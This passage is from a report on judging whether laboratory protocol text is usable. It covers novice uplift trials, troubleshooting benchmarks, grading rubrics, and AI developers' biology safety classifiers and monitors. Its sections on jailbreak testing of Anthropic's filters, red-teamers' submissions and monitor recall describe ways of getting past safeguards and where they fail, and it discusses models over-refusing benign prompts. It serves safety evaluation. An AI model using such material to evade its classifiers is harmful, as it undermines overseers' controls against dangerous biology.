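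Some of the problems were solvable. In one experiment, tumour cells that should have glowed inside mice gave no detectable signal, so the researchers selected brighter cells and ran a pilot study to find better timing. In another experiment, too few cells took up a gene. The researchers tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but gave up as costs kept rising.

Errington and colleagues could not tell why such protocols failed. The original method might never have worked as described, somebody might have left out a step, or the new team might have departed from the method without noticing. The result might also have depended on something that neither the original authors nor the reviewers had identified, and no annotator could mark that gap.

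However, a third of the protocols worked unchanged, and these were recent experiments at the limit of what laboratories could do. A routine procedure that thousands of people have carried out should fail less often.

### Novices with eight weeks in a laboratory

The cancer project's readers were professional laboratories. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous answers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

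Five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus of a kind used to carry genes into cells, and measure RNA. They received goals but no protocols, chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Nobody gave them technical help, so a supervisor could not fill the gaps in a text unnoticed.

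The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four tasks after the first.

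Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. But the main comparison was weak too, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

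A panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group would complete the three central tasks. Both forecasts were too high. But the researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, and over half the internet group succeeded. An annotator who reads a protocol and judges whether a novice could follow it is making much the same kind of forecast, and usually never learns the outcome.

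The trial doesn't show how usable any particular text was. Participants who failed may have lacked adequate instructions, or may have had them but not recognised them among everything else online. A direct test of the six features would give different groups of novices different versions of one harmless procedure, such as the yoghurt outline and the yoghurt recipe, and count how many in each group succeeded.

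The study also left out work that a real attempt would require. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and bought the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. This should have made success easier than it would be outside the study.

### Wrong advice from the AI models

Most of the AI models in the trial date from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems make fewer errors. The AI group's results are now mainly of historical interest. The internet group's results remain more relevant because they describe what novices could do with ordinary published text and video.

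*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding novices back. A mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, whereas a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

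This matches what Hong and colleagues had noticed. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. A novice would have trouble spotting such mistakes. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

Given the reanalysis, a repeat of the trial with current models would probably give the AI group better instructions. It is uncertain how much that would raise the number who finish, because correct text removes one cause of failure and people would still have to carry out the work by hand.

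Results have been very different when novices only had to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for some problems. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the best out of the models.

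Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple measure for comparing such trials. They divide how well people do with AI by how well they do without it:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A U of 1 means no uplift. For Zhang's tasks, U is about 4.2. In the laboratory, it was 1.25 for growing cells and 0.79 for the three central tasks together, though the uncertainty range for 0.79 is 0.24 to 2.62. The tasks and participants differed, so the difference between writing and doing cannot explain the whole gap between 4.2 and 0.79. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a correct written answer as a substitute for a finished experiment.

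Vaccaro and colleagues also object to reading "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They want researchers to set a limit in advance and test whether the effect falls below it, and they give fivefold uplift as an example of an effect a trial should be able to detect. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate suggests that fivefold uplift was unlikely for a typical laboratory task with the models of the time, but it doesn't rule out a smaller increase that would matter if the harm were large enough.

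### Tacit knowledge and how much of it people can write down

The usual explanation for the gap between text and results is tacit knowledge. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons designers depend on judgement they acquire by working with other designers. They thought that if a generation retired without training successors, the ability to design the weapons could fade even though the documents survived.

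Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye's synthetic cell example shows the same thing on a small scale. One scientist worked beside his colleague with the same materials but fell far short of her results, so more text would probably not have closed the gap.

Some unwritten knowledge, though, was left out only because nobody took the trouble to write it down or because the journal had a word limit. The missing details in the cancer papers were largely of this kind, since helpful authors could supply them by email. Other knowledge, such as how to move a pipette without contaminating a dish, is hard to put into words. Troubleshooting advice can replace much of the first kind. From the line "If the yoghurt does not set, the milk may have been too hot", a cook can learn what they might otherwise learn by ruining several batches.

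People may not need a mentor to learn even skills that are hard to describe. They traditionally learn sterile technique, and how healthy cells look, from someone more experienced, but most of the internet group in the novice trial grew cells successfully. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may convey such skills better than text. If so, a written protocol becomes more usable once someone posts a good video of the technique, and an annotator who sees only the protocol would not know that.

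OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a similar split between readers. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours testing a version of the AI system that did not refuse hazardous requests. They thought it had the most potential to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skills. The system also gave some wrong details that could make a moderately experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. These impressions from a few hours' use are weaker evidence than a trial, but they fit the idea that text helps most when the reader already has part of the skill.

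### What a troubleshooting test measures

Troubleshooting is the easiest part of practical knowledge to test on paper. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions, adapted from a multiple-choice set by FutureHouse, a research organisation. Each question gives a commonly published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes the result of following it and asks how to fix the procedure.

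A test question about yoghurt might describe a cook who stirs the starter into milk at 150°F, finds it still liquid after 12 hours, and asks how to fix it. The answer is to cool the milk to 115°F first. The faulty recipe has the same steps, materials and number of temperatures as the sound one, so both would score the same on a checklist of features. To answer the question, a person has to know what each step does.

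To see how hard the questions were, OpenAI gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%. OpenAI also reports a higher expert score of 54%, but has described it in two ways. In 2025, OpenAI called it the "consensus" baseline, which normally means a score for the experts' most common answers. Its 2026 report on GPT-5.6 describes the 54% as the performance of an expert at the 80th percentile, which would mean that about a fifth of the individual scientists did at least that well. It is not clear which description is correct, and the difference matters when comparing a model with a single scientist.

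The 42% score is a problem for using completeness as a criterion. These scientists knew that the protocol contained an error and knew what had gone wrong, yet the typical scientist still missed the fix more than half the time. An annotator checking a protocol for gaps usually knows neither. The score may be low partly because the scoring rejected some reasonable answers. Some of the scientists were also presumably working outside their own specialities, but annotators often will be too.

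AI models have improved less on this test than on many others. In July 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below the scientists' median of 42%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% in 2026, and OpenAI (2026) reports 41.4% for the later GPT-6 Astra. Models sometimes refuse to answer biology questions, so OpenAI also calculates an upper limit by counting every refusal as correct, which raises GPT-6 Astra's score to 45.4%. That is close to the scientists' median but still below 54%.

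The same model does much better, compared with experts, on OpenAI's other troubleshooting tests.

| Test | Questions | Expert comparison | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
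| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 60 | 80% (most common expert answer) | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The model refused so many of the multiple-choice questions that its true score could be anywhere from 63.3% to 90.0%. The experts' score falls within that range, so the result does not show whether the model beats them.

TroubleshootingBench is the test most relevant to tacit knowledge. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had personally used, and substantially altered several steps of any they had adapted from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, based on mistakes such as mixing a sample poorly. A model that scores above most experts on these questions can give advice that a reader of the original protocol would not find in print. This supports the view that troubleshooting advice can replace some hands-on experience.

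That argument is limited because each question requires an expert to describe a mistake and its result in words, which excludes know-how that experts cannot describe. TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA also describe the failure to the person answering, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which details matter before asking for help. In the novice trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

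OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) addresses part of this problem with BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which an AI system interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that everyday laboratory work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which earlier tests may miss if they use charts and images selected for scientific papers. A system that could read a blurred photograph of a novice's cells would help the novice more than one that needed an accurate written description.

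High test scores have misled people before about how much a model helps in practice. An author of the novice trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Trial participants who had o3 that summer had no higher a completion rate than people without it.

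### Completeness for a particular reader

Whether a text is complete depends on what the reader wants to do with it. None of the cancer papers was complete enough for a professional laboratory to repeat the work exactly. Some were probably complete enough for a specialist who only wanted a similar result. That is closer to the standard in patent law, which allows a skilled reader to experiment within reason. A misuse test should measure whether a reader could achieve the harmful result, not whether they could repeat the procedure exactly, because a reader who wants the result can accept any substitute that works.

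For specialists, completeness doesn't reliably separate dangerous text from safe text, because they can fill many gaps themselves. Novices may fail even with a text that looks complete to an expert. Most novices in the trial failed to finish despite having full internet access.

Novices sometimes have everything they need to complete a task. The yoghurt recipe is probably one example, since it is short, tolerates errors in most of its numbers and gives a clear result the same day. More than half of the internet group also seem to have had what they needed to grow cells, once somebody else had supplied the laboratory. But success at single tasks does not mean a novice can complete a long procedure, because each extra step is another chance to fail. A novice with an 80% chance of completing each of ten independent steps would have about an 11% chance of completing all ten.

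"No gap found for this reader" would be a more accurate label than "complete". Annotators could also give troubleshooting more weight when a procedure is new or unreliable. In the cancer project, two-thirds of the carefully reviewed protocols needed changes once work began, so a reader would often have been stuck without advice on what to change.

Troubleshooting notes are also some evidence that the writer has tried the procedure, since people tend to learn about failures by seeing them happen. That evidence is weaker now that an AI model can write plausible notes for a procedure nobody has carried out.

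## Scoring rubrics for laboratory protocols and AI answers

A rubric is a list of points for scoring a text. It replaces one hard question, whether a reader could follow the text to the end, with many small ones, such as whether it gives the temperature for a particular step. The rubric's writer has already worked out what the procedure needs, so the grader doesn't have to notice gaps unaided. This makes rubrics attractive for testing AI models, which write protocols much faster than biologists can read them. Many testers also use an autograder, an AI model that scores text against a rubric.

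The weight given to each point and the total needed to pass can matter as much as the list itself.

### RAND's rubrics for common laboratory techniques

In the RAND study *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 AI models to write protocols for common laboratory techniques and to answer questions about them. Biologists with doctorates wrote the scoring guides. According to a follow-up by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, the guides cover 48 questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items. An answer earns one point for each item it includes, with no partial credit.

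Rules like this can be too rigid. A good yoghurt recipe in Celsius would lose marks under a rubric that accepted only Fahrenheit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the RAND study as a case where the first criteria were too rigid and the researchers corrected them over several rounds.

Persaud and colleagues found in preliminary checks that their autograder matched human experts, but they wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. The scores are out of date, since the highest-scoring models were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative.

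The grading method is of more lasting interest, and Dev and colleagues tested it further. Three biologists with doctorates had graded an answer to each of the 48 questions, and the researchers compared the scores from several autograders with the biologists' average. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scoring scale, so an error of 12% on a ten-item rubric is a little over one point.

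| Grader | Whole rubric at once | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| People with little biology training | 18.7% | not tested |

The larger models did slightly better when given the whole rubric at once, and the smaller ones did better with one item at a time, although most of these differences were within the margin of error. More elaborate methods, such as having an AI model rewrite the rubric first, generally did no better and sometimes did much worse.

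An error of one point in ten is tolerable when comparing the average scores of two AI models, because some of the errors cancel out, but it is more serious when scoring a single answer close to the pass mark.

The people in the last row were three research assistants who had taken no biology beyond introductory courses. Each spent about four hours on the job, at a cost of $240, while GPT-4.1 did it in 16 seconds for 16 cents. With so few people, it isn't clear that GPT-4.1 was really more accurate than they were. Under the researchers' most conservative analysis, the difference was not statistically significant.

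The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because all 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and weak model. A current model's mistakes are probably harder to spot because they sit among correct details, so the 12% figure may not apply to its answers. Newer autograders may offset some of the added difficulty.

### The problem of step order

Persaud and colleagues named the order of steps and clarity among the remaining challenges in designing rubrics. A grader who scores each item separately will give an answer the same total whatever order its steps are in, unless the rubric has items about order.

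A rubric writer could add an item for every pair of steps, but a procedure with 22 steps has 231 pairs, and the order doesn't matter for most of them, so someone has to choose the pairs where it does. People don't seem especially good at this even with household instructions, where agreement on linking actions to their conditions had a kappa of about 0.57.

In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a protocol-writing model with a measure that combines how finely a protocol divides its steps, whether the actions are in the right order, and whether the meaning is right. A measure like this should detect a scrambled protocol, but it could also penalise a harmless swap, such as heating the pan before slicing the onions.

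### How Anthropic scored restricted answers

Anthropic has used rubrics to decide whether an answer gave away restricted information. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes AI filters that the company trained using written categories of harmful and harmless content. Anthropic paid outside testers according to how many of ten restricted questions they could get a filtered model to answer, so it needed a rule for what counted as an answer.

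An AI model wrote these rubrics. For each question, the researchers collected five answers from an unrestricted model, trained to help with any request. A model then picked out the specific phrases in each answer, grouped them by topic, and merged the five lists, keeping what most answers had in common. Each topic was worth one point, however many of its phrases appeared. Different tools for the same job shared a topic, but a temperature and a duration counted separately, even within the same step. General knowledge and safety advice mostly earned nothing.

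The pass mark was half the unrestricted model's average score on its own rubric. That average was usually about two-thirds of the topics. If a rubric had 12 topics and unrestricted answers covered eight on average, a tester's answer needed four points to pass.

For later automated tests, the researchers lowered the threshold to a quarter of the average, with a minimum of two topics. They also added a final AI judge, which considered technical depth and concrete steps as well as the number of topics. Because this judgement was separate from the count, the system marked fewer harmless answers as harmful.

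The pass mark had a large effect on the results. When the researchers required half the detail of an unrestricted answer, nine of the testers' reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions. When they required the same level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

Unlike RAND's rubrics, which biologists helped develop, a rubric made this way measures how closely an answer resembles what the unrestricted model would have written. If that model usually omits a step or gives a wrong temperature, the rubric will have the same fault.

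Sharma and colleagues found that rubrics can "fail to distinguish between general information and specific, actionable content". In an appendix, they discuss testers' answers that scored well but were less useful than the unrestricted model's. These answers contained many of the expected technical terms, but not the steps or context needed to act on them. Long answers also had an advantage, because each extra paragraph could match another phrase and irrelevant material did not lower the score.

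This finding is believable, though Anthropic had an interest in it because it makes the filters look more effective. The evidence is the researchers' own reading of the answers, and they report "many cases" rather than a count. The testers' answers were also scored by topic count without the final judge, so the finding is mainly evidence against counting topics alone.

### A keyword rubric for yoghurt

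A yoghurt rubric in this style might have seven topics:

- the temperature for heating the milk (185°F)
- the time at that temperature (10 minutes)
- the temperature of the milk when the starter goes in (115°F)
- the starter (yoghurt with live cultures)
- the amount of starter (¼ cup per quart)
- the incubation temperature (110°F)
- the incubation time (4 to 12 hours)

If good recipes cover about two-thirds of these on average, the half-detail pass mark is three. Here are two new texts to score alongside the recipe and outline from the earlier example.

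*Dairy science.* "Dairies often heat milk to 185°F. The live cultures in yoghurt grow well at 110°F but may die above 115°F, and they take 4 to 12 hours to acidify milk."

*Scrambled recipe.* "Whisk ¼ cup of yoghurt with live cultures into a quart of milk at 115°F. Heat the milk to 185°F and hold it there for 10 minutes. Pour it into jars and keep them at 110°F for 4 to 12 hours."

| Text | Score out of 7 | Passes? | Could a novice make yoghurt from it? |
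|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 7 | yes | Yes |
| Scrambled recipe | 7 | yes | No, because the heat kills the starter |
| Dairy science | 5 | yes | No, because it doesn't say what to do |
| Outline | 1 | no | Perhaps, after a few spoiled batches |

A strict grader might not give the dairy science passage the point for 115°F, since the passage doesn't mention adding a starter, but it would still pass with four points. A judge that looked for concrete steps, like the one Anthropic added, would probably reject it. The scrambled recipe is harder to reject because it has concrete steps and every technical detail. Rejecting it would require knowing that 185°F kills the bacteria.

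### Fifty steps in a row

Sharma and colleagues also offer a simple model of how much missing detail matters in a long task. The task has N steps, and the reader has to complete all of them. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step when the reader has an answer as detailed as the unrestricted model's, 50% with half the detail, and 5% with less than that. Based on their most successful tester, they suppose that someone facing the filters gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the other 40%. The average chance per step is then:

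0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of finishing the whole task is this number multiplied by itself N times, or 0.77^N.

| Steps | Full detail (95% per step) | Mixed detail (77%) | Half detail (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 8% | 2 in a million | 1 in a quadrillion |

For a 50-step task, mixed detail therefore cuts the average chance of success by a factor of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. The median reduction is larger because a few runs in which the reader gets full detail unusually often raise the average chance of success.

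The model is an illustration with acknowledged limits. It treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, and it assumes the reader cannot recover from an error, although a real person could ask a follow-up question. The success rates are rough assumptions, and real attackers may do better or worse than the testers.

The chance of completing the procedure depends heavily on whether the reader can recover from failed steps. Suppose the reader notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success. Both tries fail only 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%, of the time, so the chance of success per step rises from 77% to about 95%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps rises from 2 in a million to about 7%. This estimate is too high, since a second try with the same wrong instruction will usually fail in the same way. But it suggests that in a long procedure,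 troubleshooting advice could help more than a lot of extra detail elsewhere.

The model is a reason to require every necessary detail rather than count features. A text with full detail on 49 of 50 steps and almost none on the last would score 98% on a count, but a reader's chance of success would be 0.95^49 × 0.05, or about 0.4%, compared with 8% for the complete text. A text with half the detail throughout would meet Anthropic's half-detail pass mark, even though under the company's own model nobody could complete a long task with it. Counting is less misleading for a short procedure like making yoghurt.

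Requiring every step assumes that the reader has nothing else to consult. If a protocol has 50 steps and the fiftieth is in an ordinary textbook, a text with the other 49 is nearly as dangerous as the complete one, but a filter that required all 50 would let it through. Requiring every step is better for estimating whether someone could succeed with the text alone, but counting steps is better for flagging a text that is nearly complete.

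### Reporting both kinds of score

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports both. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a harmless but difficult test in which a model writes instructions for genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants through its pollen.

The main score runs from 0 to 10. To reach any level, an answer must also meet the requirements of every level below it, so one missing essential can hold it at 2 however good the rest is. AISI treats a score of 5 or more as feasible. A second score, called partial credits, gives 1 to 4 points for each requirement the answer meets, regardless of which others it meets. Partial credits can distinguish, for example, two answers that both score 2 because they lack the same component but would score 3 and 8 if they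 had it.

The strict score is only as reliable as its grader, though. AISI's autograder scored every answer ten times and took the median. It rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, feasible. Human experts checked a small sample of the answers it had rated feasible and downgraded more than 70% of that sample.

A common reason was that the rubric required the answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The autograder tended to accept a generic description, but the experts did not. Repeating or averaging the grading cannot fix this error because the autograder is lenient every time.

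Pencharz and colleagues question whether naming the vector makes success much more likely. If it doesn't, the rubric was at fault rather than the autograder. They also report that the autograder gives low scores to valid methods missing from the rubric, sometimes credits an answer with information it doesn't contain, and cannot check facts.

*BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which describes an AI system for designing biology experiments, uses a 100-point rubric that is closer to a count. Some points come from a checklist of what the protocol must do. In two other parts, the grader starts from full marks and takes off 1 to 4 points for each defect. A protocol with one fatal defect could therefore still score 96. That may be reasonable for comparing systems, but it would be a poor guide to whether the experiment would work. The grader also takes off two points for each unrelated procedure, which should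 discourage the padding that helped some answers in Anthropic's tests.

### Checking the autograder

Several groups that published protocol tests in 2026 checked their grading, but their checks are hard to compare.

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between rubric scores and experts' preferences and concludes that the rubric is a reliable substitute for expert judgement. But the correlation is across only seven AI systems. It is good evidence that the rubric ranks systems much as experts do, but much weaker evidence that it scores an individual protocol correctly. The three experts agreed only moderately with each other (Kendall's W of 0.495, where 1 means identical rankings).

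*LabCompiler* (2026) had two experts independently re-score 30% of the protocol repairs that an AI judge had graded, on the same 0–2 scale. This is a more direct check because it compares scores for the same repairs.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks based on published protocols, and its autograder receives one criterion at a time. The paper reports no significant difference between the scores of two grader models, but both models could have made the same mistakes. Dev and colleagues' results favour giving a large model the whole rubric, but they tested much older graders, so their advice may no longer apply.

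Correlations can also easily miss leniency like that of AISI's autograder. If an autograder scored every answer two points higher than the experts did, it would rank the answers identically and the correlation would be perfect, but many more answers would pass. For deciding whether text is usable, it would be more informative to report kappa and how often the autograder and the experts agree on whether an answer passes.

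### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what AI developers should publish about their tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and a developer's report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each. For a test with a rubric, the developer should say who wrote the rubric, what their qualifications were and how it was checked. The other grading requirements depend on who does the grading.

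| | Human graders | Autograder |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what graded | Qualifications, number and recruitment | The model and any changes to it |
| How they graded | Instructions, whether grading was blind, how disagreements were settled | Instructions, an example prompt, whether there were repeated runs and how they were combined |
| How reliable it was | A measure of agreement between graders | Whether anyone compared it with people or another autograder, and how well they agreed |

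A developer that never checked its autograder can still get full credit on the last point by briefly explaining why, because STREAM rates how well a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are. Readers at least learn that there was no check. The standard also lets the developer choose the measure of agreement and names rank correlation as one acceptable option, so a report could earn full credit without revealing that the autograder is lenient.

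Outsiders have the most trouble judging whether a rubric contains the right items, because the items themselves can be hazardous. Dev and colleagues withheld the biology rubrics for this reason. Under STREAM's solution, the developer shows the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many such details privately. It argues for publishing more because testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure, and a wider group of experts could find problems that the first reviewers missed.

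## OpenAI's biology categories and a cybersecurity scheme

A company that runs a chatbot cannot write a separate rubric for every biology question its users might send, so it needs a general rule for sorting answers. OpenAI published the main parts of its rule in July 2025, in the system card (a safety report issued with a new model) for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code.

### Three categories of biological text

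OpenAI divides text related to biological threats into three main categories:

- *Biological weaponization* is help associated with real weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- *High-risk dual use* is "any meaningfully uplifting assistance" that enables someone to design, modify, propagate, stabilise or deploy a biological agent that replicates itself. OpenAI notes that this includes work on vaccines and medicines.
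- *Low-risk dual use* is general explanation that "would not directly empower someone" to do laboratory or computer-based research, or to acquire materials for genetic engineering or other high-risk work.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for weaponization help, regardless of the level of detail. The model may answer questions on dual-use subjects, but without detailed, actionable assistance, so the level of detail largely determines whether a dual-use answer counts as high or low risk.

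The definition of low risk does not specify whether "someone" is a novice or an expert, so it is unclear which category a text like the yoghurt outline belongs in.

The two dual-use definitions also use different tests. High-risk text must provide meaningful uplift, while low-risk text must not directly empower anyone. A routine protocol from an undergraduate laboratory manual seems to meet neither definition, because it tells the reader what to do but adds little to what anyone could look up. The yoghurt recipe has the same problem. It helps a reader propagate a self-replicating biological agent, the bacteria in the starter, and would be high-risk if the definition did not include the words "meaningfully uplifting". Annotators need information from outside the passage to judge uplift, whereas they can find details such as temperatures in the text itself.

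OpenAI acknowledged "policy gray areas" where experts do not fully agree, and thought its policy was more likely to block harmless answers than to let dangerous ones through. When 16 testers with relevant doctorates tried to get forbidden biological information from the system, 16 of their 179 submissions scored above OpenAI's risk threshold on a rubric. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided, after manual review, that its policy allowed the content.

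A user could also collect many low-risk answers and combine them. OpenAI considered this risk low because novices had not gained much from ChatGPT agent in a test with two quizzes about dangerous agents. Average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. But each quiz lasted an hour, and the researchers had designed the test to detect only a large effect. OpenAI's threat model involves someone questioning the system for weeks or months, so the quizzes provide little evidence about what a user could gain by collecting answers over that time.

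### The monitor's results on hard examples

Two programs check the model's answers before a user sees them. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides which category the answer belongs to and whether to block it.

| Program | Task | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Find biology among all conversations | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
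| Reasoning monitor | Find high-risk dual use and weaponization among biology conversations | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

The exact formula for F1 is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For every 100 hazardous examples in its test, the reasoning monitor caught about 84 and also flagged about 46 harmless examples.

OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. The test included successful jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The monitor presumably catches a larger share of ordinary hazardous answers, but its precision in everyday use could still be lower than 0.647 because hazardous conversations are rare.

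Biologists labelled the test examples and calibrated their judgements with one another, but OpenAI did not publish a kappa or any other measure of their agreement. This matters more than usual because many of the examples were chosen because they lie near the boundary. Some of the monitor's errors may be cases where another biologist would have chosen the same label as the monitor.

### What changed in 2026

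OpenAI still uses a taxonomy of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both describe a monitor that assigns each answer to a part of the "threat taxonomy" and blocks high-risk answers. The cards give three examples of dual-use help that the monitor restricts in biology and chemistry: troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process.

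A toxin does not replicate itself, so the second example goes beyond the 2025 definition of high-risk biology. Only the first example matches one of the six features. Advice on improving or scaling up a process is for readers who already have a working procedure, so a passage could give such advice and still score very low as a set of instructions. For instance, someone who already makes yoghurt by the litre might need only a sentence about cooling large vats.

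The boundary now also depends more on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter boundary for high-risk situations, while vetted life-science organisations can get some dual-use answers that other users cannot. The effect is clearest in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has a similar programme for vetted defenders. Given the same requests to write a program demonstrating a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under the programme's settings, so a label on the text cannot explain the difference.

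OpenAI now uses three sets of prompts, which it calls severe, dual use and benign, to test how its models answer biology questions. SecureBio also ran its own test, BioTIER, with the safeguards switched on.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe prompts: safe answers | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI, dual-use prompts: safe answers | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI, benign prompts: not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
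| SecureBio, prompts that a model should refuse: refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio, benign prompts: allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

SecureBio's refusal figures are much lower than OpenAI's safety figures, even though OpenAI tested the models without the monitor. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best systems refuse more than 90% of its high-risk prompts. Part of the gap probably arises because an answer with substantive but general information can pass OpenAI's test but counts as a failure to refuse in BioTIER. SecureBio noted that answers in this group vary a good deal in risk.

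For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the monitor's recall is 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Biology recall was 83.8% in 2025, but the test examples were different, so the increase is not good evidence that the monitor improved. The recall figures are also hard to interpret without precision, which the table omits, because a monitor that blocked everything would have 100% recall.

### Meaningful facilitation

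OpenAI's older training method taught models to decide from the request whether to answer in full or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could go wrong by asking OpenAI's o3 the same technical question in two wordings, one of which sounded slightly more sinister. The model refused that one and answered the other in full, with numbers and a list of components.

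For GPT-5, OpenAI used the newer method, which applies the test to the answer instead. For most illicit activity, the test is now whether the answer provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Yuan and colleagues name four dimensions of meaningful facilitation, which only partly overlap with the six features.

| Dimension | Closest of the six features |
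|---|---|
| Procedural guidance | Ordered steps, and the materials, quantities and conditions that go with them |
| Troubleshooting | Troubleshooting |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | None. A home address has no steps. |
| Ideation (suggesting what to do) | None. An idea may come before any procedure exists. |

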